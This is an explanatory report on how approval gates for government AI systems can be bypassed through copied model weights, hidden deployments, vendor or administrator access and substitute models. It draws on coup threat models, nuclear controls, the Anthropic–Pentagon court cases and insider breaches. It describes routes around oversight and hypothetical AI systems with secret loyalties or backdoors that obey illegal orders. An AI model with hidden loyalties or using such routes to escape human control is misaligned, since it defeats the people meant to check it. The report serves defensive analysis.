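# How approval requirements for government AI can be bypassed through unguarded model copies, undeclared deployments and vendor access

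## What is an authorization gate, and how can a second copy defeat it?

An authorization gate is a control that blocks a command to an artificial intelligence (AI) system until named people approve it. Some proposals would place these gates on AI systems that governments use for dangerous work, such as directing armed drones, so that no official could give the order alone. Each gate covers one installation of an AI model. An official can avoid the approvals by running the same model elsewhere, or by reaching the guarded installation through an account that the gate does not cover. How much protection the gate provides therefore depends on what else officials could use, such as spare copies, test machines, contractors' accounts or other models that can do the same job.

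### Weights, deployments and quorums

A current AI model is, for practical purposes, a computer file. The file contains the model weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Custody of the weights means physical and technical control over who can copy, move, change or delete them. Depending on the agreement, the agency that uses the model, the developer or a cloud company may have custody.

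The file does nothing by itself. A ministry can use it only through a deployment, which is one running installation together with its hardware, software, data connections and accounts. The same weights can support any number of deployments. A defence ministry might use identical files to run one deployment for planning operations, another for translating intercepted messages and a third on which engineers test updates.

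An authorization gate is part of a deployment. It can sit between the person who gives a command and the model, or between the model and the equipment that carries out the command. Its quorum is the number of approvals it requires out of all eligible approvers. With a quorum of three of five, any three approvers can let a command through, so the system still works when two of the five are ill or unreachable. Three refusals block a command because only two approvers are left.

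*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes more elaborate rules for authorizing what AI systems do. A request fails if any evaluator with a veto rejects it or if rejections reach a set number. It passes if neither happens and approvals reach the quorum. Otherwise, it is escalated for further review. Riskier actions need a larger quorum, a more varied set of evaluators or a human reviewer. The evaluators can be programs rather than people, and requiring approval from five programs does not restrain an administrator who controls all five.

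### Why a government might want several approvals

One reason is that a single approval step may leave a consequential action resting on one fallible judgment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. More checks help only if they tend to fail in different ways. Five reviewers who read the same faulty summary will probably approve the same faulty order, and reviewers who lack information or any practical ability to refuse add nothing. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that armed forces automatically send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to higher levels of review and ensure that a model's output can never set off an attack directly.

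The other reason is abuse of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this concern at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to follow the order, civil servants have to process it, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups. The authors also cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when the US attorney general and then his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. (The next official in line did dismiss him. The refusals made the order costly without stopping it.)

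AI staff could replace the people whose refusal now stops unlawful orders. Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human subordinates, but a developer could train an AI workforce to obey one person. In one scenario in Forethought's report, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out illegal orders. Forethought calls this problem "singular loyalty". It also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties that tests fail to find, and of a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

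For autonomous weapons, the authors suggest two ways of restoring the check. Commanders could divide the weapons among many lower-ranking officers, so that a general can use a large force only by going through human subordinates. Or a large group of weapons could act as one force under an authorization gate, which requires several people to approve orders before they take effect. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

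This is a forecast supported by invented scenarios. All three dangers assume AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared, but the underlying mechanism can operate in smaller steps. If an office once needed 200 analysts to compile a list of the government's opponents and now needs ten, 190 fewer people could object or talk to a journalist. A gate restores only a little of that resistance, because it might have five people who could refuse an order, while an army has many thousands. Having so few people makes it more important that nobody can bypass them.

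### The effective threshold

The number on the gate is easy to state and can be badly misleading. A better measure is the effective threshold, the smallest number of people who can get the act done by any available route, gated or not. Take an act *a*, such as ordering a drone unit to fire. Let *R(a)* be the set of all routes that suffice for the act, and for each route *r* let *n(r)* be the smallest number of people that the route needs. The effective threshold is then

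$$T(a) = \min_{r \in R(a)} n(r)$$

Suppose a ministry's main deployment requires three of five officials to approve a command. The company that supplied the system keeps a support account, which two of its employees together can use to issue the same command. One engineer also still has working credentials for a test copy that was left running after a trial and forgotten. That engineer can issue the command alone, so the effective threshold is one person.

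| Arrangement | Main deployment | Vendor account | Test copy | Effective threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quorum raised to five of five | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Test copy removed | 3 | 2 | none | 2 |
| Test copy removed and vendor account closed | 3 | none | none | 3 |

Requiring all five officials to agree leaves the threshold at one, because the engineer can act without them. Removing the test copy raises the threshold only to two, because two people can still use the vendor's account. The official quorum matters only if that account is also removed or requires at least three people.

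An auditor who works out the minimum from a list of known routes gets only an upper limit, because adding a route can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If the auditor in the example had not heard about the test copy, the answer would have been two, which is too high and would have made the system look safer than it was. This is why undeclared deployments matter, meaning those that the bodies meant to oversee them do not know about.

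The closest formal treatment is by Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, an unreviewed preprint from the Chinese security company Havenlon. They look for the combinations of "trust domains" that can cause a given action. A trust domain is everything under shared administration, ownership or control, however many machines or job titles that covers. They count the normal workflow as well as the powers to update a system, recover lost credentials, override a restriction, switch it off or invoke the action some other way.

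Their result is a list of combinations, whereas the effective threshold is a single number, the size of the smallest combination. They call a combination minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough, so minimal combinations can differ in size. The ministry example has twelve: the ten possible trios of approvers, the pair at the vendor and the lone engineer. Its effective threshold is therefore one. The full list is more useful to a defender because it identifies who could act as well as how many people are needed.

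Wu and colleagues apply the method to a protocol from their own company. The protected action ordinarily requires five trust domains. Three are enough, in the right combination, if the people involved can replace the digital certificates that the components use to recognise one another, which is a kind of maintenance power most systems need. Wu and colleagues analysed a model of the protocol and did not test installed equipment, and they leave open whether a real installation would have other ways around the requirement. The number of domains is also not the number of people, since one domain may employ fifty people or be controlled by one.

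They also distinguish two kinds of failure, which helps in classifying incidents. In a bypass, the act happens by a route that never touches the gate, such as through a second copy of the model. In the other kind, the act passes through a gate that someone has disabled, misconfigured or fed with false approvals. For example, an administrator who replaces the five approvers' accounts with accounts of his own can give every approval himself. The quorum equals the effective threshold only if every workable route around the gate requires at least as many people as the quorum, and no group smaller than the quorum can change the gate's rule, supply its approvals or turn it off.

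### What the number leaves out

A spare copy of a model counts as a route only if it is capable enough for the act and has the data, credentials and connections the act requires. The forgotten test copy in the example had working credentials for the drone unit. Without them, it could still have written the order, but no drone would have accepted it, and the threshold would have been two.

Even within one deployment, a gate may therefore be hard to bypass for one act and nearly useless for another. Firing a weapon takes a command link, but searching tax, travel and telephone records for political opponents takes only the records and a computer, so a copy with no outside connections can do it. A route around the gate also doesn't have to provide all of a government's power. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from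 intervening.

Time and the risk of detection are missing too. A one-person route that takes six weeks and sets off alarms may be less attractive than a three-person route that takes an hour. A defender could count only the routes that a faction could finish before someone noticed and stopped it, but would then have to estimate how good the monitoring is. Forethought notes that reviewing logs after the event helps mainly when a plotter would need many harmful responses from a model. In a military system, one harmful response might be enough, and reviewing the log would come too late to undo the damage.

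The count gives every person equal weight, but three approvers whom a president can dismiss and replace the same day may be easier to win over than one judge with tenure. The count also depends on when it is made. A hidden system might need forty people to build it, any of whom could expose it, but only one to command it once it exists. Forethought worries that advanced AI could also do most of the building, which would reduce the number of people needed at that stage.

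The measure is still useful. A low effective threshold shows that few people are needed, though showing that they could succeed takes further work.

### Why a nuclear lock is a poor model for an AI gate

Nuclear weapons have long had rules that require people to act together. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, describes a two-person rule under which at least two cleared and certified people must be present during any authorized access to a weapon. Each must understand the task and be able to recognise an incorrect step. Many weapons also contain a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents arming. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapon design, this lock needs two different codes at nearly the same moment, so that no single person can arm the weapon.

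The position of the lock matters as much as the number of codes. *The secret code is 00000000*, a mailing-list post from June 2004, distinguishes the permissive action link, which is part of the bomb and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, from controls on the missile or other launch vehicle. If a weapon has only the launch control, someone who detaches the bomb leaves that control behind, and only the bomb's other safety mechanisms can prevent its use. Later American locks also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, and it stays inoperative until a factory rebuilds it.

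An authorization gate on an AI deployment resembles the launch control. It regulates the installation around the model, so it does not restrict someone who takes the weights elsewhere. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several people would protect the model more directly, but the hardware that runs it must still be able to read the weights.

Model weights are harder to keep in custody than a nuclear weapon because they can be copied. A stolen bomb is missing from its bunker, and making another takes plutonium or enriched uranium and an industry to process it. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a search for missing items finds nothing, and the copy performs exactly as well. The Department of Defense defines custody of a nuclear weapon as responsibility for controlling its transfer, its movement and access to it. Custody of weights also has to cover duplication,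 and a single lapse is enough to defeat it, since the copy can itself be copied. Forethought recommends that developers record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check it regularly to confirm that nobody has altered them. This check can detect tampering but not copying, because copying doesn't change the original and a perfect copy has the same fingerprint.

The US military supplements the locks inside its nuclear weapons with other safeguards. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) combines design features with operating procedures, security and safety rules, whose stated purpose is to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. AI gates are weaker to begin with, so they would have to rely more on the measures around them.

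### Four routes around the gate

In the simplest case, someone with access to a model's weights copies them and runs the copy on other hardware, where no gate exists. The number of people needed depends on who can read the weights and who controls enough computers to run them, and a senior insider may be able to do both. Forethought regards senior executives at AI developers as a particular danger because they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. It suggests requiring several people to approve access to any version of a model without its built-in restrictions.

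An official can set up a parallel system without stealing anything, by creating a second deployment with its own hardware, data and accounts that the first system's overseers cannot see. The weights may be properly licensed and the purchase may look routine. Forethought describes a military counterpart, in which a leader abuses procurement procedures to assemble a personal guard. Whoever designs the second system decides whether it has an authorization gate, and strict custody of the official copy does not help if the supplier will sell another.

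Vendor access gives people a way into the guarded deployment itself. Contractors who maintain a system often have privileged access, meaning administrator rights to change the system, its logs or its access rules. A few employees with these rights might issue a command directly, add their own approvers or suspend the gate during "maintenance". They might also be able to remove the evidence. Because none of this requires a copy, the gate can be bypassed even when the official inventory of models and machines is complete and correct.

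The faction can leave the guarded model alone and use a substitute that is good enough for the act. The substitute may come from another supplier, which the government may have engaged for sound reasons, or it may be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Even perfect custody of the guarded model does not prevent this. Whether the substitution works depends on how much worse the substitute is at the particular task and whether it can get the data and connections the task needs.

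## Who holds the weights when a government buys a frontier model?

An official who wants to run a second copy of a guarded model has to get the weights from whoever holds them, and the government may not hold them. An agency that buys a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) may receive the weights or only the right to send questions to a model on a company's computers.

For any deployment, it helps to ask who can copy the weights, who can change the model (through further training or by installing another version), who can read users' prompts, and who can switch the model off. Copying matters most to anyone trying to bypass an authorization gate, but the public argument in the United States in 2026 has mostly been about who can switch the model off.

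### Four ways to deliver a model

The weights may never leave the vendor. In that case, officials send prompts over a network to the vendor's machines and get answers back. The vendor's staff can copy the weights, replace the model and switch the service off, and they can read the prompts unless the contract or the design prevents it. A faction inside a ministry would have to steal the weights or get help from the vendor to obtain a copy. But it might not need one. If the approval gate sits between the ministry's users and the service, the faction can bypass it by using a second account with the same vendor.

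A vendor that controls access to a model can cut off every customer, as an episode in June 2026 showed. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including some of its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. In the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, reports the company's explanation that it could comply in time only by disabling access for all customers. He objects that no rules describe how anyone may turn off such a model. A foreign ministry that relied on the service would have lost the models because of an order from Washington to a company in San Francisco.

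In the second arrangement, the vendor supplies the weights to a cloud company or defence contractor, which runs the model on a platform approved for government work. The vendor can lose all four powers without the government gaining all of them. The platform's administrators control the machines, so they may be able to copy the weights and read the traffic unless encryption or access rules prevent it.

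A government can also run the model on its own hardware and cut that hardware off from outside networks. The vendor then cannot see prompts, send updates or shut the model down. Isolation offers much less protection against insiders. An administrator with access to the weights may be able to copy them to another machine on the same isolated network, and the vendor could not detect it. Government staff could also train the model further, which can make it less likely to refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

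Some drones, vehicles and laptops have to run a model without any connection, so each must carry its own copy of the weights. These copies will usually be of weaker models, because the largest models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. Someone who captures or keeps a device may also get the weights, unless the hardware protects them. While a device is out of contact, nobody can switch it off remotely, and a central authorization gate can block a command only if the device is built to wait for approval.

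| Arrangement | Who can copy the weights | Who can change the model | Who can read prompts | Who can switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's own service | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, and vendor unless the design prevents it | Vendor |
| Third party's government cloud | Cloud administrators, unless encryption prevents it | Cloud operator or customer, by installing another version | Customer, and possibly cloud operator | Cloud operator or customer |
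| Isolated government hardware | Government administrators | Government administrators | Government administrators | Government administrators |
| Field devices | Anyone who can extract the file from a device | Whoever services the device | Whoever holds the device or collects its logs | Whoever holds the device |

The table shows defaults, which follow from who administers the machines. A contract can forbid actions that the table shows as possible. If contractors run a government's isolated hardware, they would hold the powers listed for government staff in the third row.

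### What could Anthropic do to Claude after delivery?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of one of these arrangements, between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Judge Rita Lin issued the order on 27 August. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

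The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, among other things. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a status Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging or subverting national security systems through their suppliers.

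Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Most of this assumes that the vendor keeps access to the model after handing it over.

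The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. On the department's systems, Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to a main defence contractor. Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or view the department's prompts. The deployed model is also static, so it does not drift or degrade by itself.

Anthropic also can't quietly send a revised version, as a software company might. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud providers and the department then test the new model before the department approves it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't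 see the scores and the tool can't intervene.

These findings are fairly strong evidence about Claude Gov on the department's systems. They rest on a declaration from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, and the court called the facts undisputed without inspecting the systems. But the department and its contractors operate those systems, and the department had strong reason to contradict the declaration if it could. It offered no evidence against it. The administrative record contains no description, even a general one, of how Anthropic could technically disable a deployed model. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim that it could, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

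It does not extend to the ordinary commercial service, where Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Two parts of the government were therefore using Claude under quite different controls.

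The findings establish that Anthropic could not reach the deployed model. Because the dispute was about what Anthropic could do, they do not show how many people at the cloud companies, at the contractors and in the department could copy the weights, which matters to anyone designing an approval gate.

### A usage policy without a technical control

Anthropic could enforce the two prohibitions in its policy only by contract. The district court wrote that Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" the policy "technologically" and had no direct view of how the department used the model. An official who broke the policy would have faced no obstacle except any refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude, and Anthropic would probably have learned of the breach only if somebody told it.

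Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a declaration of 24 March, he explained that this referred to a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at the meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of Anthropic's prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policies.

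If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the call would have made Anthropic something like an approver. But nothing in the deployed model would have enforced the call, so if an officer had gone ahead without telephoning, the command would still have gone through, even though the officer would have broken a contract. To make the call a technical requirement, someone would have had to build a check into the deployment and keep control of that check.

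The government's lawyers later put forward a different theory, that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Taking custody at delivery does not prevent this, because anything the vendor has trained into the model comes with the file, even on a machine with no outside connection. Forethought's concern about secret loyalties is the same problem, except that the hidden instruction might favour a head of state or a company executive.

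The obvious defence is to test the model before approving it, which the department and the cloud providers already do. Judge Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why its tests would miss hidden biases. Her criticism was fair in that case, but it doesn't prove that the tests would find a carefully hidden behaviour.

### Why a second court ruled for the Pentagon

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded what the statute allows. Anthropic challenged the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

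On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI purchases during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

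On 25 September these two judges formed the majority that upheld the designation, 2–1. In the central passage of his opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary and contractually authorized. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

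The two decisions conflict less on custody than their outcomes suggest. In these passages the majority discusses Claude's design, whereas the district court's finding about access concerned what Anthropic could do after delivery. Both can be right, because a model's training can lead it to refuse an order even when it runs on an isolated computer that its maker cannot reach.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so, unlike approval gates, they are present in every exact copy of the model, even in an undeclared deployment. This makes them a useful second barrier against a faction with a stolen copy. But a faction able to retrain the model can try to remove them, and a model can't be relied on to recognise every unlawful order.

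The majority also held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the statute does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the judges took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier that openly limits its product for ethical reasons can be the same kind of risk under the statute as a saboteur.

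Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In her view, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside the statute and cannot justify a blacklisting, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a republished news report. (The summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statutory definition. That would have been a reason to join the majority, and the summary has probably lost the word "not".)

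Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government filed its opposition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The case was still open that month. Meanwhile, the appeals court's ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

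If the ruling stands, it will give vendors a reason to avoid building limits into models for military customers. Anthropic lost the case and may have overstated the ruling's reach, and a later court might confine it to suppliers in an unresolved contract dispute. Still, the case shows other vendors that they can lose a customer by openly declaring limits.

### OpenAI's agreement and the classified networks

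OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department soon after the February directives. OpenAI says that the department uses its models only through the cloud, that OpenAI runs the safety system around them, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that OpenAI claimed to have obtained every safety term Anthropic had wanted, plus additional guardrails.

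On paper, this leaves the vendor with more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A cloud-only rule keeps the weights off field devices, such as drones or vehicles that nobody can reach, but it does not settle who administers the cloud. A safety system that OpenAI runs could also stop a request while it is being made, which Claude Gov's monitoring tool cannot do. How much this would restrain an official depends on whether the system can block requests on a classified network, whether OpenAI's staff can see enough to judge them, and whether the department can switch the system off or bypass it.

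The cleared employees would also be outside the chain of command, and they might notice an unlawful use and refuse to help with it. Their presence would restore a little of the human resistance that Forethought fears losing, but it would also put more people with inside access near the deployment. Some vendors' engineers work directly alongside military units.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal message that the news site The Information published and the district court describes. He was writing about a competitor hours after his own company had lost the customer, so his verdict is weak evidence about how the system works. OpenAI's favourable account is also weak evidence, because OpenAI signed the agreement and had to defend it in public.

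OpenAI also said that it could terminate the contract, as it could any other, if the government broke the terms, but that it did not expect to need to. The Council on Foreign Relations piece treats this as a paradox of enforcement. The effect of termination depends on who holds the weights. If OpenAI's employees really run part of the deployment, they can stop running it. If Anthropic had ended its agreement, the static copies of Claude would have kept working until the department or its contractors removed them.

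Even a vendor that can shut off a government's access to its model may not be free to do so. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national security, to obtain Claude without restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, but in a public directive three days later he said that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months while the department changed suppliers. A leader willing to misuse a model would presumably be willing to use such powers against a vendor that tried to withdraw it.

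The department has since added more suppliers, reaching eight agreements in May 2026 to bring AI to its IL6 and IL7 networks. Impact Levels (ILs) are US defence grades for cloud environments. IL6 covers Secret data, and the Pentagon also uses "IL7" for more highly classified networks. Claude's June 2025 authorization had covered IL4 and IL5, which are for unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

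These grades concern how sensitive the data in an environment may be, but they do not determine who can copy the weights of a model running there. On the same network, one supplier might keep its weights encrypted under its own control while another might hand the file to the department. An auditor would therefore have to ask the four questions about each supplier's deployments separately. The answers would go out of date when a supplier moved a model to another cloud or an agency set up a new installation.

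### A check for outsiders is also a lever

Vendor custody has opposite effects on a gate's effective threshold, depending on what the vendor's employees can do. Suppose a command needs the approval of *q* officials, and that *v* employees of the vendor must also let it through. The official route then needs *q* + *v* people. If the vendor's administrators can issue the command themselves, and the smallest group able to do so has *a* members, the effective threshold is

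$$T_{\text{vendor}} = \min(q + v,\ a)$$

If approval requires a quorum of three and the agreement of one vendor employee, the official route takes four people. But if two of the vendor's administrators can bypass everyone else, two people are enough, so involving the vendor has made the system weaker than the original quorum of three.

Under government custody, the vendor drops out. Let *g* be the smallest number of government administrators who can copy the weights and run them with the necessary connections, or who can change the gate:

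$$T_{\text{government}} = \min(q,\ g)$$

The threshold is the smallest number of administrators who can do this, which is one if an administrator can act alone and three if the government has made it impossible with fewer. Taking custody away from the vendor does not by itself change the threshold. It replaces one group of administrators with another and removes an approval that came from outside the government.

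An outside party would ideally be able to stop a command but not issue one. In the formula, this means keeping *v* and making *a* as large as possible. A vendor that runs only a filter, with no credentials for the weapons or databases behind it, comes close. Hegseth objected to vendors having the power to stop commands. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

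His objection has some force even for readers who distrust him. A vendor that can stop an unlawful operation can also stop a lawful one because of a pricing dispute, a mistaken safety alarm or pressure from another government, as customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discovered in June. Such an interruption would be serious for an armed force that depends on the model during combat. Requiring the vendor to give notice before withdrawing a service would reduce this risk, but it would also give a faction time to finish an unlawful operation.

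There is also a democratic objection. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* agrees with Anthropic's positions but argues that the people and their elected representatives should set such limits, because a company that attaches policy conditions to a defence contract is making a decision that belongs to Congress. This is persuasive about who should write the rules, but it doesn't settle who would notice if officials broke them. If Congress banned a use of AI while the executive branch held the weights, the machines and the logs, a violation might leave no trace visible to outsiders.

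Vendors are not especially independent guardians either. Anthropic told the district court that the government's measures, if left in full force, could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies would accept a loss of that size to block one suspicious command, particularly if they could see only part of what was happening. A check that requires a vendor to risk losing its largest customers is likely to fail when the pressure is greatest.

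When a government holds the weights, no company can interrupt its operations, lawful or unlawful, or notice that officials have started a second deployment. Restraint then has to come from controls inside the government, starting with controls on the administrators of the machines that store the weights. If the technician who backs up those machines can also restore the backup elsewhere, that one person can make a copy even if the main deployment requires approval from three of five people.

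## What can a contractor's administrators do inside a government system?

Administrators need privileged access, meaning powers that ordinary users lack, to install updates, restore lost files and reset forgotten passwords. This access usually lets them do more than those tasks require. An administrator who can reset a user's password can log in as that user, and one who can restore a backup can often restore it on a different machine.

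An authorization gate is a program, so it needs maintenance too. In a typical design, it looks up the approvers in a directory of user accounts, checks their approvals against a rule in a settings file, passes the command on with a credential that the drones or databases accept, and writes a log. An administrator of the directory can add an approver. Whoever can edit the settings can lower the number of approvals required, and whoever can read the credential can send a command straight to the drones or databases, which cannot detect that nobody approved it. An administrator of the machines may be able to start a second instance of the model with no gate in front of it. Anyone who can edit the log can then remove the evidence.

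Large organisations try to divide these rights among several people. In a small team, one engineer may hold all of them.

Many of these engineers work for companies. Federal departments used to run their own servers, but when they moved to cloud computing, the cloud companies' employees took over much of the maintenance, as the news organisation ProPublica explained in a 2025 investigation of Microsoft. The move made computing cheaper and more flexible, but the government lost some control over who could access its information.

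### Insiders with valid accounts

Edward Snowden is the best-known example of what one contractor can do. He worked at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, first as a systems administrator employed by Dell and from spring 2013 for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in a 2016 review that he had removed about 1.5 million documents from the agency's networks, starting in the summer of 2012. (Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, disputed several of the review's other claims. The number copied also doesn't show how many anyone read or passed on.)

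Much of Snowden's access came with his job, but he may have gained some of it through a colleague's password. In February 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian employee had typed his own password at Snowden's terminal and that Snowden had captured it. A few weeks earlier, Snowden had denied stealing passwords.

The agency did not stop the copying. Snowden asked for medical leave and flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and the first newspaper articles appeared on 5 June. Within weeks, the NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators. That December, officials told *The New York Times* that they might never know everything he had taken, partly because the Hawaii site lacked up-to-date software for monitoring what staff did on the network. One person had been able to copy the files without help, and the agency had no reliable record of the copying. The same two gaps would let an administrator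 copy model weights unnoticed.

Snowden worked quietly for months, but an engineer at the software contractor Opexus did most of his damage in about an hour, after the company had decided it could not trust him.

Opexus supplies more than 45 federal agencies with software for handling records requests and internal investigations, and it hosts the data for some of them. It hired twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in October 2023 and March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorization. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider*, the company's background checks covered seven years, which would not have reached back to 2015. It has since extended them to ten years.

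*Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg News investigation republished by Claims Journal, reports that an Opexus customer discovered the convictions. The customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, vetted Sohaib before letting him work on its files and warned Opexus about both brothers. Opexus dismissed the brothers in a video meeting on 18 February 2025.

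The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of what happened next. Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he tried and failed to connect five minutes later. Muneeb's account still worked, and at 4:56 he locked other users out of an agency's database and then deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, some of which held sensitive investigative files. He also asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, and that evening he copied 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission onto a USB drive.

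Accounts differ on how many databases were deleted and over what period. Claims Journal cites a report by the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, which counted more than 30 and placed the deletions during the dismissal meeting. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* gives a higher count and spreads the deletions over "several hours". A guilty plea and a jury verdict now support the central facts. Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, and a jury convicted Sohaib the next month of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his plea.

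Agencies noticed the problem because their systems stopped working. Opexus told them in late February that two "disgruntled employees" had deleted databases. Some of the data was never recovered, and several agencies had to tell members of the public that their records requests were lost.

Opexus's obvious failure was forgetting to close the account, and it has admitted that it handled the dismissals badly. But closing the account on time would have helped only because Opexus already knew it had a problem. In a letter to the company, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) also asked what safeguards had limited the deletion of data. On any working day, one account could apparently have deleted the databases of many agencies without anyone else's agreement.

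The brothers had misused their access earlier. On 1 February, while Opexus still trusted them, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and gave it to his brother. No dismissal procedure would have prevented that. After his dismissal, Sohaib also claimed in an email to dozens of federal employees that everyone at the company used the same username and password for the databases. He had a grudge, so the claim may be false. If it is true, nobody could have told from the database logs which employee ran a command.

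### An escort who cannot judge the work

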